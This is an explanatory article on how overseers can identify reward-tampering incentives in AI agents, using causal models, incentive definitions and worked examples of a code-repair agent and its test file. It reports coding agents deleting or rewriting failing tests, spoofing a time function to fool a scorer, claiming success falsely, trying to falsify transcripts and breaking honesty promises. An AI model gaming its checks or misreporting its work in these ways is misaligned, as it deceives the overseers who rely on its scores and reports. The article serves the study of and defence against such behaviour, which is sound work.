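# Identifying reward-tampering incentives from the data overseers can collect

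## Reward tampering and the data overseers can collect

Reward tampering happens when an artificial agent raises its reward, a numerical score, by interfering with the process that produces it instead of doing the task it is meant to measure. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries different actions and learns to favor those that earn more reward. The reward comes from a system that people have to build, and the agent can often access part of that system.

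Suppose an agent is given a program with a bug and edits the code to fix it. A test file then runs a list of checks, each comparing a result from the program with the expected one. The agent scores 1 if the checks pass and 0 otherwise. It can earn the 1 by fixing the bug or, if it has permission to write to the test file, by deleting the check that fails. The overseers, meaning the people and systems that train, test, score and monitor the agent, receive the same score either way.

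Coding agents tamper with rewards in practice. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for such agents, lists among their shortcuts "test-oracle tampering", which means changing tests, expected outputs or stored reference files. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents exploit tests. It uses ordinary coding tasks whose tests have been changed to contradict the written specification. Agents are instructed to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so they can pass only by cheating. GPT-5, the best performer among the models tested, passed 54% of the tasks in one set of multi-file repairs. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat.

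Only some of those passes involved tampering. Some agents rewrote the tests, but others wrote code that recognises a test's input and returns the expected answer, which exploits a weak test without changing it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, reserve the word "tampering" for inappropriate influence on the reward process, which covers everything that turns what happened into a score: sensors, files, reward code and human raters.

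They also divide tampering by where the agent interferes. Reward function tampering changes the rule that converts information into a number. Examples include editing the checks in the test file and meddling with the human feedback from which overseers train a reward function. Input tampering leaves the rule unchanged and corrupts the information that reaches it. Zhong and colleagues describe how models such as o3 replaced a computer's time function to trick a scoring pipeline. The models did not need to change the scoring rule, because it now received false times.

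Everitt and colleagues illustrate both types with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds toward a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there. Two floor tiles store how much a rock and a diamond are worth, and stepping on a tile flips its value between −1 and +1. The initial values wrongly favour rocks, and visiting a third tile, the "user", corrects them. An agent that maximises the reward it receives sets both values to +1 and then collects everything. In the input version, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera lens and walk to the goal area. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter trained agents on a simpler grid of the same kind. The tampering agent collected more reward but fewer diamonds than an agent designed not to tamper, so comparing them by reward alone would have favoured the wrong agent.

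The grid's designers have to stipulate that two of the tiles are a reward function, because nothing in the description of the tiles marks them as one. They also have to stipulate the conditions they were counting on, namely that the agent does not step on the value tiles or avoid the user. Without these stipulations, flipping a tile is another legal move. For this reason, Everitt and colleagues hold that reward function tampering is undefined in a standard model of an agent and its environment. Any diagnosis of tampering therefore depends partly on what the overseers intended before they collected any data.

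### A causal model of the test file

The remaining ingredients are causal. They concern whether the alteration earned the score and whether the agent would have passed without it. The usual language for such questions is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl did most to develop. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a set of observed variables, a function that determines each of them, and background inputs with a probability distribution. Three observed variables are enough for the repair agent. $D$ is the agent's action, which is 0 if it works only on the program and 1 if it also tries to change the test file. $X$ is the state of the test file, which is 0 if intact and 1 if altered. $U$ is the score.

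$$D = f_D(\varepsilon_D), \qquad X = f_X(D, \varepsilon_X), \qquad U = f_U(D, X, \varepsilon_U)$$

The $\varepsilon$ terms stand for whatever the model leaves out. For example, $\varepsilon_X$ might stand for whether a file permission blocks the write, and $\varepsilon_U$ for how hard the bug is.

A causal diagram shows only the arrows, here $D \to X$, $X \to U$ and $D \to U$, without the functions or numbers behind them. The arrow $D \to U$ is the route the overseers want, from honest work to score, while $D \to X \to U$ is the tampering route. Leaving out an arrow is a strong assumption because it rules out any direct effect, whereas including one means only that an effect is possible.

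An intervention, written $do(x)$, sets a variable from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. In the equations, $do(X=0)$ replaces $f_X$ with the constant 0 and leaves the other functions unchanged. Overseers perform this intervention when they restore the original test file just before scoring. Zhong and colleagues did so in one of their conditions, but they also made the file read-only for the agent. An agent that notices this restriction may work differently, in which case the change affects $D$ as well as $X$.

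Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, make the independent-errors assumption, that the background inputs are unrelated to each other. Bareinboim and colleagues allow any dependence among them. If the repair agent targets the test file mainly when the bug is hard, then bug difficulty is part of both $\varepsilon_D$ and $\varepsilon_U$, and independence fails unless the overseers measure difficulty and add it to the model.

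### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three layers, and each has a version for the test file.

- Seeing: among past runs that ended with an altered test file, what share passed? In symbols, $P(U=1 \mid X=1)$.
- Doing: what share of runs would pass if the overseers restored the test file before every scoring? This is $P(U=1 \mid do(X=0))$.
- Imagining: this run altered its test file and passed; would it have passed with the file intact? Over many such runs the answer is a probability, $P(U_{X=0}=1 \mid X=1, U=1)$, where $U_{X=0}$ is the score the same run would have received under $do(X=0)$.

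An action that improves outcomes can be associated with worse outcomes in observational data. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic that gives one treatment to the oldest fifth of its patients and another to everyone else. In one setting of the paper's model, the records show no recoveries on the first treatment and 37.5% on the second. Yet 40% of all patients would recover if everyone received the first treatment, and only 30% if everyone received the second. The records are misleading because the oldest patients would not recover on either treatment. Logs of a repair agent can mislead in the same way. If the agent alters the test file only when it cannot fix the bug, runs with altered files may pass less often than other runs, even though each alteration made its own run more likely to pass.

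The imagining question is harder still because it concerns one run under two incompatible settings, which makes it a cross-world quantity. As Shpitser and Pearl (2012) point out in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, nobody can run an experiment in which the same person both receives and does not receive a treatment.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that these gaps are the normal case. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of a lower layer does not determine every answer at the layer above. Full logs therefore leave some questions about interventions open, as do full results from every possible trial for some cross-world questions. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*,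 later proved a version that defines "negligible" topologically instead of by probability.

There are exceptions. If the score copied the state of the file, so that every altered file passed and every intact one failed, trials would settle every cross-world question about it. The theorem also concerns data without further assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result, and much of their chapter explains how a causal diagram can support an inference from one layer to the next.

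### When data settle an answer

A quantity is identifiable if the available data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. In Shpitser and Pearl's formulation, the quantity must be computable from the data in the same way in every model of a given class.

Suppose the agent alters the test file in half of its runs, and half of the runs pass whether or not the file is altered. When the overseers restore the file before scoring, half of all runs again pass. Let $p$ be the share of file-altering runs that would have passed with the file intact. In the restored condition, runs that would have left the file alone anyway and pass make up a quarter of all runs. Runs that would have altered the file make up half of all runs, and a share $p$ of them pass. Hence $1/2 = 1/4 + p/2$, and $p = 1/2$. Although $p$ describes what would have happened in past runs had the file been intact, overseers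 can calculate it from the logs and one trial in which they restore the file. The same algebra works whenever the file has just two states.

The algebra no longer works when the same question is restricted to runs in which the agent altered the file *and passed*. The standard way to prove that no other method can answer it from the data is to give two models that produce the same data but give different answers. The pair below adapts an example from Bareinboim and colleagues about a patient who took a treatment and died. In both models, half of the repairs are good, and the agent alters the file in half of its runs regardless of how good the repair is.

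| Repair | Model A, file intact | Model A, file altered | Model B, file intact | Model B, file altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Faulty | fail | fail | fail | pass |

In model A, the agent's changes to the file are cosmetic. In model B, the agent rewrites the checks so clumsily that good repairs fail and faulty ones pass. Both models produce the same logs of actions, files and scores, and the same results in every trial that sets the action or the file. They differ on whether a run that altered the file and passed would have passed without the alteration. Every such run would have under A and none would have under B, so tampering accounts for none of those passes under A and all of them under B.

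Inspecting the repairs would distinguish A from B here, but it would not help if the hidden difference were something nobody records, such as the random seed of a flaky test.

*STAR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training against reward hacking (the wider family of ways to earn reward without doing the task), uses the same construction on scores alone. In its first model, every answer is clean. In its second, every answer exploits the form in which the scorer reads it and would score a fixed amount lower in a standard form. The recorded scores have the same distribution in both models, so any detector that relies on them alone will raise false alarms in the first, miss exploits in the second, or both. The paper proposes scoring each answer a second time in the standard form, which helps only against attacks that make the two scores differ.

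Data that do not identify a quantity may still confine it to a range, in which case the quantity is partially identifiable. With the numbers above, the probability that a tampered pass would have been a pass anyway could be anything from 0 to 1, but if 90% of runs had passed with each version of the file, it would have to lie between 8/9 and 1. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) recommends partial identification for a model's goals, since several different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. Further trials or assumptions may narrow a range. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) includes both in its list of candidates, but distinguishes trials that someone could run from cross-world assumptions, which no trial can measure.

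### What overseers can collect

Logs are the easiest data for overseers to collect. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. In one, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then said the conversion was complete. Logs like these are observational data. Agents can also target the logs themselves. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that tried to fool an automated scorer and worked on ways to falsify their own transcripts.

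Randomised trials measure the effects of interventions, the "doing" layer of the causal hierarchy. Overseers can randomly assign which runs get a writable test file, or run the same tasks under each condition, as Zhong and colleagues did. In their experiments, hiding the tests reduced cheating to near zero but also hurt honest performance. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and prevented agents from editing the file, but left other ways to cheat. When agents could stop and flag a task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate in the multi-file set fell from 54% to 9%.

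Audits record the true outcome, which the score leaves out, usually for only a sample of runs because checking every run is rarely practical. *SpecBench* (2026) does this with a second set of tests that the agent never sees. It measures reward hacking as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. This gap grew with task complexity. It does not isolate tampering, because an agent that merely fits its code to the visible tests also produces a gap.

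Overseers can rerun an agent from a saved state, which has no real counterpart in medicine. They can copy the whole situation just before the agent opens the test file, then continue the run once with the file writable and once with it locked. Whether the two continuations count as the same run depends on what happens to the random inputs after the copy. Park and Lee ask experimenters to state such capabilities explicitly, since a well-defined counterfactual may still be impossible to test experimentally.

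Overseers can also change the agent's training. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) compares a model trained on a faulty reward with a control model trained on the correct one, and attributes the difference between them to the reward. Training on the faulty reward made it harder for a monitor to catch reward hacking by reading the model's written reasoning. Because this kind of experiment compares two agents, it provides evidence about what a reward tends to produce, but only indirect evidence about why one particular run passed.

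There are four views on what overseers need to identify reward-tampering incentives. The first is that a causal diagram is enough, because it shows which variables affect which, and therefore where an instrumental control incentive (the formal term for an incentive to influence a variable as a means of increasing utility) is possible. The second is that no data are enough, because the definitions of tampering refer to cross-world quantities, which logs and trials almost never determine. The third is that experiments are enough, because overseers can copy, pause and rerun a software agent, as doctors cannot do with a patient. The fourth is that bounds are enough, because a range of possible values can support a decision even when the exact value cannot be determined.

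## Four questions a tampering diagnosis can ask

People who disagree about whether data can reveal tampering often have different quantities in mind. A diagnosis may concern the set-up (would altering the test file raise the score?), the agent (would it alter the file if it thought that would raise the score?) or a particular score (did this run pass because the file was altered?). It may also concern the proxy, which is the quantity overseers score in place of their true target (will a higher score keep meaning better repairs?). Each question needs its own definition, and the definitions fall on different layers of Pearl's hierarchy.

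### Does the set-up reward tampering?

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and colleagues begin with an informal test. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it is able to cause the event and the event would raise its observed reward. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues replace this with a formal condition, the instrumental control incentive. Let $\mathbf{pa}$ be the decision context, meaning whatever the agent can observe before it acts, such as the bug report. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy is one that maximises the expected score. The set-up gives an incentive to control $X$ in that context if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

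$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}]$$

for some alternative action $d$. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, state the "some" explicitly in an earlier version of the definition.

The right-hand side is the average score. The left-hand side, with its nested subscript, is easier to read with numbers. Suppose the repair agent faces a batch of hard bugs. If it spends all its time on the program, it fixes 60% of them. If it also attacks the test file, it has less time for repairs and fixes 50%. The attack alters the file in 90% of runs. Honest work also alters it in 10% of runs, because a build tool sometimes overwrites the expected outputs with whatever the program now produces. A run passes if the file is altered or the bug is fixed, and these two events are independent. Honest work therefore passes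 in 64% of runs (the 10% with an altered file, plus 60% of the other 90%). The attack passes in 95%, so every optimal policy attacks the file.

To find $U_{X_d}$ for the honest action, $d=0$, take one run under an optimal policy.

1. Hold its background inputs $\varepsilon$ fixed.
2. Work out what state the file would have been in if the agent had worked honestly. This is $X_0(\varepsilon)$, and it is "intact" in nine runs out of ten.
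3. Go back to the run in which the agent attacked the file. Keep everything else about it, including the time the agent lost, but put the file into the state from step 2.
4. Score the program. The result is $U_{X_0}(\varepsilon)$.

The average over runs is 55%, because the build tool would have altered the file anyway in 10% of runs, and half of the remaining 90% pass on merit. Since 55% differs from 95%, the agent has an incentive to control the test file. It would lose 31 points instead of 40 if it switched entirely to honest work, because it would also get back the time it spent on the attack. The nested term excludes that recovered time, so it isolates what the agent gains through the file.

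Side effects do not count, so there would be no instrumental control incentive on a log file that had no influence on the score, even if every optimal policy changed it. The definition also requires the incentive to hold under every optimal policy. If the bugs were so easy that honest work always passed, honest work would be optimal too, and the incentive would disappear because tampering would add nothing to the score.

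However, because the condition contains "$\neq$" rather than "$<$", it can hold even when the agent has no incentive to tamper. Suppose the overseers add an integrity check that fails any run with an altered file. Honest work is now optimal, but the condition still holds because the score would change if the file were in the state an attack would have produced. The agent's incentive is to keep the file intact. Carey and colleagues allow for this, since on their reading the agent can either gain from controlling the variable or lose from being unable to. To show that an instrumental control incentive on the test file is an incentive to tamper, overseers must also establish whether the agent gains by altering the file or by keeping it intact, and which uses of the file they consider inappropriate.

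The condition also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, consider human raters who receive advice from a second AI system. The advice may make the raters harder to manipulate, but the agent still has an incentive to manipulate them, because their preferences remain on the causal path from its behaviour to its feedback.

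### The incentive as an indirect effect

Statisticians had a name for the gap between the two sides of the condition before anyone applied it to agents. It is a natural indirect effect. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines it for a change from a reference action $d^*$ to another action $d$:

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}[U_{d^*,\,X_d}] - \mathbb{E}[U_{d^*}]$$

The agent keeps taking $d^*$, while the file is as it would be if the agent had taken $d$. When the attack is the reference and honest work is the alternative, the effect is 55% minus 95%, or −40 percentage points.

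Pearl's example is a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and aspirin may also affect the disease. To find the effect that runs through aspirin, a doctor would withhold the drug and give each patient the amount of aspirin that patient would have taken while on the drug. The doctor cannot learn that amount without giving the patient the drug. Fixing everyone's aspirin at one dose does not help, because it blocks the effect through aspirin and leaves only the drug's direct effect.

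The same problem arises with the repair agent. The build tool's accident happens in a world where the agent worked honestly, while the rushed repair happens in one where it attacked the file. The 55% figure assumes that the two are unrelated. It would be 60% if the accidents would have fallen only on runs with faulty rushed repairs, and 50% if they would have fallen only on runs with good ones. Ordinary trials of honest work and of the attack show how often accidents and good rushed repairs each occur, but not how often they coincide in the same run. This is why the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls such nested terms cross-world.

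The independent-errors assumption supplies the missing link. In a model as simple as this one, Pearl shows that the effect then reduces to quantities that overseers can estimate:

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \sum_x \mathbb{E}[U \mid d^*, x]\,\bigl(P(x \mid d) - P(x \mid d^*)\bigr)$$

Here that gives $1 \times (0.1 - 0.9) + 0.5 \times (0.9 - 0.1) = -0.4$, as before.

In this example, the incentive is certain and only its size is in doubt, because any figure between 50% and 60% is far from 95%. If honest work never touched the file, $X_0$ would always be "intact", and the nested term would reduce to an ordinary intervention in which the agent attacks the file and the overseers restore it before scoring.

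### Is this agent disposed to tamper?

An incentive is a property of the set-up, so every agent in that set-up faces the same one, but a given trained agent may not act on it. Carey and colleagues say that incentives predict behaviour only imperfectly, and only if we assume the agent is "smart enough" to do what serves its goals.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, study a disposition they call reward-seeking. They define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour is causally sensitive to its beliefs about what its grader, the process that scores it, prefers. For the repair agent, let $B$ be its belief about how scoring works. Under $b_1$ it believes that the score will come from the test file it can edit, and under $b_0$ that it will come from a protected copy. The tampering disposition is then

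$$P(D=1 \mid do(B=b_1)) - P(D=1 \mid do(B=b_0))$$

This quantity belongs to the "doing" layer. The overseers can give the agent the belief $b_1$ in one group of runs and $b_0$ in another, then compare how often it targets the file. The treatment is unusual because the overseers change what the agent believes about the scoring without changing the scoring itself.

Changing one belief without disturbing others is hard. Højmark and colleagues found that a model taught that one authority prefers a coding style may infer that other authorities want it too. A model that adopts the grader's favourite style might therefore be trying to please its users. Their remedy is to set the grader $G$ against another authority $A$, such as the users. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style $f$ and the users prefer the opposite, $\neg f$. A second copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the rate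 at which a copy uses $f$, the contrastive gap is

$$R(G_f, A_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, A_f)$$

and a positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues treat the result as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs, since a model may think about graders in coding tasks and not in ordinary conversation. The definition also leaves out habits. An agent that deletes failing tests whatever it believes about the scoring has a disposition of zero under this definition, even if it deletes them in every run. Overseers can find out how often an agent alters test files by counting. The belief-based definition is meant to predict whether the agent would stop if it thought altering them no longer raised its score.

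### Was this high score due to tampering?

Now take a run that has already altered its test file and passed. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study the standard measure for such cases, the probability of necessity:

$$\mathrm{PN} = P(U_{X=0}=0 \mid X=1,\, U=1)$$

This is 1 minus the "imagining" probability of the previous section, so it is the chance that the run would have failed with the file intact. Epidemiologists and courts ask the same thing about a patient who was exposed to a chemical and fell ill. The probability of necessity and sufficiency covers all runs, including those that left the file alone:

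$$\mathrm{PNS} = P(U_{X=1}=1,\; U_{X=0}=0)$$

It is the share of runs that would pass with an altered file and fail with an intact one. A third measure, the probability of sufficiency (PS), is the chance that a run which failed with an intact file would have passed with an altered one. Tian and Pearl give the relation between the three:

$$\mathrm{PNS} = P(X=1, U=1)\,\mathrm{PN} + P(X=0, U=0)\,\mathrm{PS}$$

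Unlike PNS, PN depends on when the agent tampers. Suppose the agent always fixes 60% of bugs and can never fix the other 40%, and an altered file again passes everything. PNS is 40% regardless of when the agent tampers. If it alters the file only for the bugs it cannot fix, PN is 1, because every tampered pass would have failed without the tampering. If it alters the file only for the bugs it can fix, PN is 0. An overseer needs PN to decide whether to revoke a particular pass, but PNS is more useful for deciding whether the file is worth protecting on every run.

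Both measures are cross-world, and in general data give only a range for each. They remain the standard definitions, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) builds on them.

The answer also depends on which counterfactual the overseers consider. They can ask whether the program would have passed the original tests, or whether the agent would have passed if it had not tampered. In the earlier example, restoring the file after an attack would leave half of the runs passing, but 64% would have passed if the agent had never attacked the file, because it would have had more time for the repair. Tampering therefore looks more decisive under the first counterfactual.

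*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a paper on detecting reward hacking, uses a test of the first sort to label individual responses. A response counts as hacking if it earns the reward while a loophole exists and fails once the loophole is removed. When the loophole is in the scorer, the researchers rescore the same response with a scorer that lacks it, which they can do because the response is fixed text. The test does not show whether the model would have found an honest answer if there had been no loophole.

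### Will the proxy keep tracking the true target?

The remaining question is what will happen once training pushes the score up. Let $J(\pi, R)$ be the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns under reward function $R$. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies by $J$ in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, then cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen under the proxy, but lower under the true reward. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, the two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, even though the proxy gives no reward for the kitchen.

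Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may randomise freely, the two rewards can avoid being hackable only if one of them is constant. Almost every useful proxy is then hackable, so hackability gives overseers little guidance about the policy their training will produce.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tie the definition to a starting point. They take a base policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$, such as the agent before reinforcement learning, and require the proxy $\tilde{R}$ to correlate positively with the true reward $R$ over the situations and actions that this policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for $\tilde{R}$ ends up with

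$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

so that the overseers would have done better to stay with the base policy. The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never sensible proxies to begin with.

Proxy breakdown in this sense is a comparison between policies, so it belongs to the "doing" layer. A correlation in old logs cannot replace that comparison, because a positive correlation does not establish that the policy with the highest proxy score also does best on the target (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026). The comparison is not cross-world, but it does require the overseers to measure the target. Wang (2026) describes a test environment, Countdown-Code, where this is possible. A model there may solve an arithmetic problem or manipulate the program that tests its answer, and the researchers can check the arithmetic directly. Few software repairs allow such a check,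 and without one even a perfect trial of both policies yields only their proxy scores.

For the repair agent, let the true target be the share of bugs that are really fixed. Switching from honest work to the attack raises the pass rate from 64% to 95% but lowers real fixes from 60% to 50%, so the pass rate has broken down as a proxy. If the attack took no time, the pass rate would rise to 96% and real fixes would stay at 60%. This would not be reward hacking by the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, although more than a third of the passes would be false. Their threshold detects harm to the target, and tampering can make a score worthless without causing that harm.

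*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) has a finer scale, named after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The scale runs from "benign", where optimising the proxy still helps, through "weak", where further optimisation becomes useless, to "strong", where it makes the true outcome worse.

### Where the answers come apart

A set-up can reward tampering even when the agent has no disposition to tamper. The repair agent, for example, may work honestly whatever it believes about the scoring. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a proposal for building incentives into AI assistants, puts this in economic terms: an incentive that does not enter an agent's decision problem has zero elasticity, meaning that it does not change what the agent does. An agent that has not noticed its write access will also leave the file alone, but it may be disposed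 to tamper once it believes that tampering is possible and would be rewarded. Overseers therefore cannot tell from clean logs alone whether an agent is indifferent to the incentive or unaware of it.

In the reverse case, the overseers score every run against a protected copy of the tests and do not tell the agent. The copy that the agent can edit no longer affects its score, so the agent has no incentive to control it, but an agent disposed to tamper will edit it anyway. Højmark and colleagues ran experiments with this structure, in which they taught models false beliefs about graders. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 broke a promise of honesty in 87% of runs under one belief and 9% under the opposite one. The task was the same in both conditions, so a difference in real incentives cannot explain the gap.

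Training can also encourage hacking that it never rewarded. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) report that a model can become more prone to reward hacking even when the labels on its training outcomes are perfect. Half of the reasoning traces they analysed mentioned a test case, and in 32% the model stated an intention to pass the tests. Wang reports a related effect in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns by imitating examples. A small fraction of leaked hacking examples was enough for models to pick up the behaviour. Neither result measures whether the behaviour depends on the model's beliefs about a grader, so these models may have acquired something closer to a habit than to a disposition in the sense above. Both results count against inferring that a reward is faulty because an agent cheats.

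A pass can depend on an altered file even when nobody has tampered. If the agent works honestly on a bug it cannot fix, and the build tool overwrites the expected outputs in the process, the run passes only because of the overwrite, so its probability of necessity is 1.

Finally, a proxy can fail without any interference in the reward process. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars earn reward for the average speed of all vehicles, as a proxy for short commutes. The cars learn to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway moves freely and average speed rises, while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely. The speed measurements are accurate throughout. Skalse and colleagues treat reward tampering as a special case of reward hacking, but they call the line between tampering and other ways of gaming a reward "somewhat imprecise". Their reason is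 that a reward function could in principle penalise every form of tampering if the state it scores included the effects of tampering.

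## The case that a known causal diagram is enough

The size of an instrumental control incentive depends on how the same run would turn out under two different actions, so overseers can rarely measure it. But in some systems they can prove that the incentive is zero without collecting data. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) argued in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* that a causal diagram alone is enough to identify which variables an agent can have an incentive to control, and therefore which parts of a system need extra protection.

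The argument is most persuasive for software agents, because their designers build so much of the system. They decide which files the agent can write to, which copy of the tests the scorer reads, and whether the agent still has access when scoring begins. They may not know how hard the next bug will be or what the agent has learned, but they don't need to know either to draw the diagram. They can also draw it before anyone trains the agent, and use it to compare training methods without running them. If the diagram excludes an incentive, it does so for every agent in that set-up, however capable, whereas tests of a present-day agent couldn't support such a claim about its successors. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues describe their designs as robust to arbitrary increases in capability.

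### The path criterion

The diagrams in question are causal influence diagrams, which mark one variable as the agent's decision and another as its utility. For the repair agent these are the action $D$ and the score $U$. The central theorem of *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, covers diagrams with a single decision:

> A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from $D$ through $X$ to $U$.

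A directed path follows the arrows forward and may pass through other variables. The repair agent's diagram contains $D \to X \to U$, so it admits an incentive on the test file. The difficulty of the bug affects the score, but the agent cannot change it, so the diagram admits no incentive on it. The diagram also admits none on the log file from the previous section, which does not affect the score.

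A short proof shows that a missing path excludes the incentive. If no directed path runs from $D$ through $X$ to $U$, then either no directed path runs from $D$ to $X$ or none runs from $X$ to $U$, because two such paths would join at $X$.

- Suppose no path runs from $D$ to $X$. In any given run, $X$ would then have been the same whichever action the agent took. Replacing $X$ with $X_d$, its value under another action, changes nothing.
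- Suppose no path runs from $X$ to $U$. The replacement may change $X$, but the score does not depend on $X$, even indirectly.

Either way, $U_{X_d} = U$ in every run. The two averages in the definition of the incentive are therefore equal under every policy, but the definition requires them to differ. This argument uses no probabilities and doesn't need the independent-errors assumption, because it holds separately for each setting of the background inputs. Logs and trials don't determine most cross-world quantities, but here the diagram determines one exactly.

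The other half of the theorem is that the criterion is complete. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, explains this as ruling out incentives from the graph whenever that is possible. For any diagram with a path, the proof constructs a model in which the incentive exists. Every variable is 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. In the repair agent's case, the file is altered exactly when the agent attacks it, and a run passes exactly when the file is altered. The only optimal policy is to attack, which scores 1. If the file were instead in the state honest work would have left it in, the score would be 0. A more lenient criterion would clear some diagram with a path, and would be wrong about the model constructed this way for that diagram.

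The theorem covers one decision, but a real repair agent takes many steps. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, describes how to get around this by treating the agent's whole policy as a single decision. The analysis then no longer shows which step an incentive belongs to.

The criterion does not depend much on the exact definition of an incentive. Everitt and colleagues also explain the incentive by imagining two copies of the agent's decision, one that affects the environment only through the test file and one that affects it in every other way. An incentive on the file exists if the first copy can change the score. They report that a rival test from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, whether the agent would act differently if its decision had no influence on the variable, leads to the same condition on the graph. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines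 what it means for an agent to cause an outcome intentionally, and proves that this too requires a path from the decision to the outcome and another from the outcome to utility, so a diagram that lacks either path rules out intention.

### Why "admits" is weaker than "has"

A path shows that at least one model with this diagram has the incentive, but the overseers' system may be a different model. Everitt and colleagues point out in the reward-tampering paper that a diagram can therefore establish that an instrumental goal is absent, but never that one is present.

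A scorer might use the test file only to see whether it contains any checks. The arrow $X \to U$ belongs in the diagram, but an agent that can only edit individual checks gains nothing by editing them. In Model B from the first section, altering the file makes good repairs fail and faulty ones pass. This changes the outcome of every run, but half of all runs pass whether or not the file is altered. If the agent can't tell which repairs are good, altering the file leaves its expected score unchanged, so it has no instrumental control incentive.

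So a path in the diagram shows overseers where there could be an incentive to tamper with the reward. To find out whether there is one, they still need the functions and probabilities, or some experiments.

### A recommender before and after its redesign

The main example in *Agent Incentives* is a system that chooses which posts to show a user and earns reward for clicks. Posts influence the user's opinions, and opinions influence clicks, so the diagram contains the path

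$$\text{posts} \to \text{influenced opinions} \to \text{clicks}.$$

The system may therefore have an incentive to change what the user thinks. It might do better with more emotional users, for example, if their clicks are easier to predict.

Designers can do little about the first arrow, since anything people read may change their minds. Everitt and colleagues therefore remove the second. They reward the system for *predicted* clicks, using a separate model of the user's original opinions to make the prediction. Influenced opinions no longer affect the utility, so by the theorem the system has no instrumental control incentive on them. It still has one on predicted clicks, so it keeps choosing posts that would have appealed to the original user.

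For example, suppose the system must suggest either five cat posts or five panda posts, one after another, and the user leaves at the first post they don't click. They have a 50% chance of clicking each cat post. They have only a 40% chance of clicking the first panda post, but reading it makes them so fond of pandas that they click all the rest. The panda series earns 2 clicks on average and the cat series 0.97, so a system rewarded for real clicks shows pandas. A predictor that holds the user's opinions fixed gives every panda post a 40% chance. It predicts 0.66 clicks for the panda series, fewer than the 0.97 for cats, so the redesigned system shows cats.

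The redesign keeps the arrow from posts to opinions. If every available post changes the user's opinions, the redesigned system will still change them, though it gains nothing from doing so.

It also depends on how designers train the predictor. If they use ordinary logs, the predictor will learn that users almost always click the fourth panda post in a row, so its predictions will include the effect of the changed opinion. One remedy is to train it only on posts that users saw individually, but this discards most of the data a platform collects.

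### Removing arrows from the reward process

Everitt and colleagues apply the same method to reward tampering. Their agent acts at several time steps, and its reward function may change between them. Let $\Theta_t$ be the reward function at time $t$, $S_t$ the state of the environment, $A_t$ the action and $R_t$ the reward. For a standard agent, the tampering path is $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$. The agent's action at time 1 changes the reward function, which then determines the reward at time 2.

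They call one way to break this path current-RF optimisation (RF stands for reward function) and credit the idea to Schmidhuber. The agent evaluates possible futures with the reward function it has now. The predicted $R_2$ then depends on $\Theta_1$, which the agent can no longer influence, so the arrow $\Theta_2 \to R_2$ disappears. A repair agent of this kind would judge each plan by the tests as they stood when it made the plan. Deleting a check would not help it, because the plan would still have to satisfy that check.

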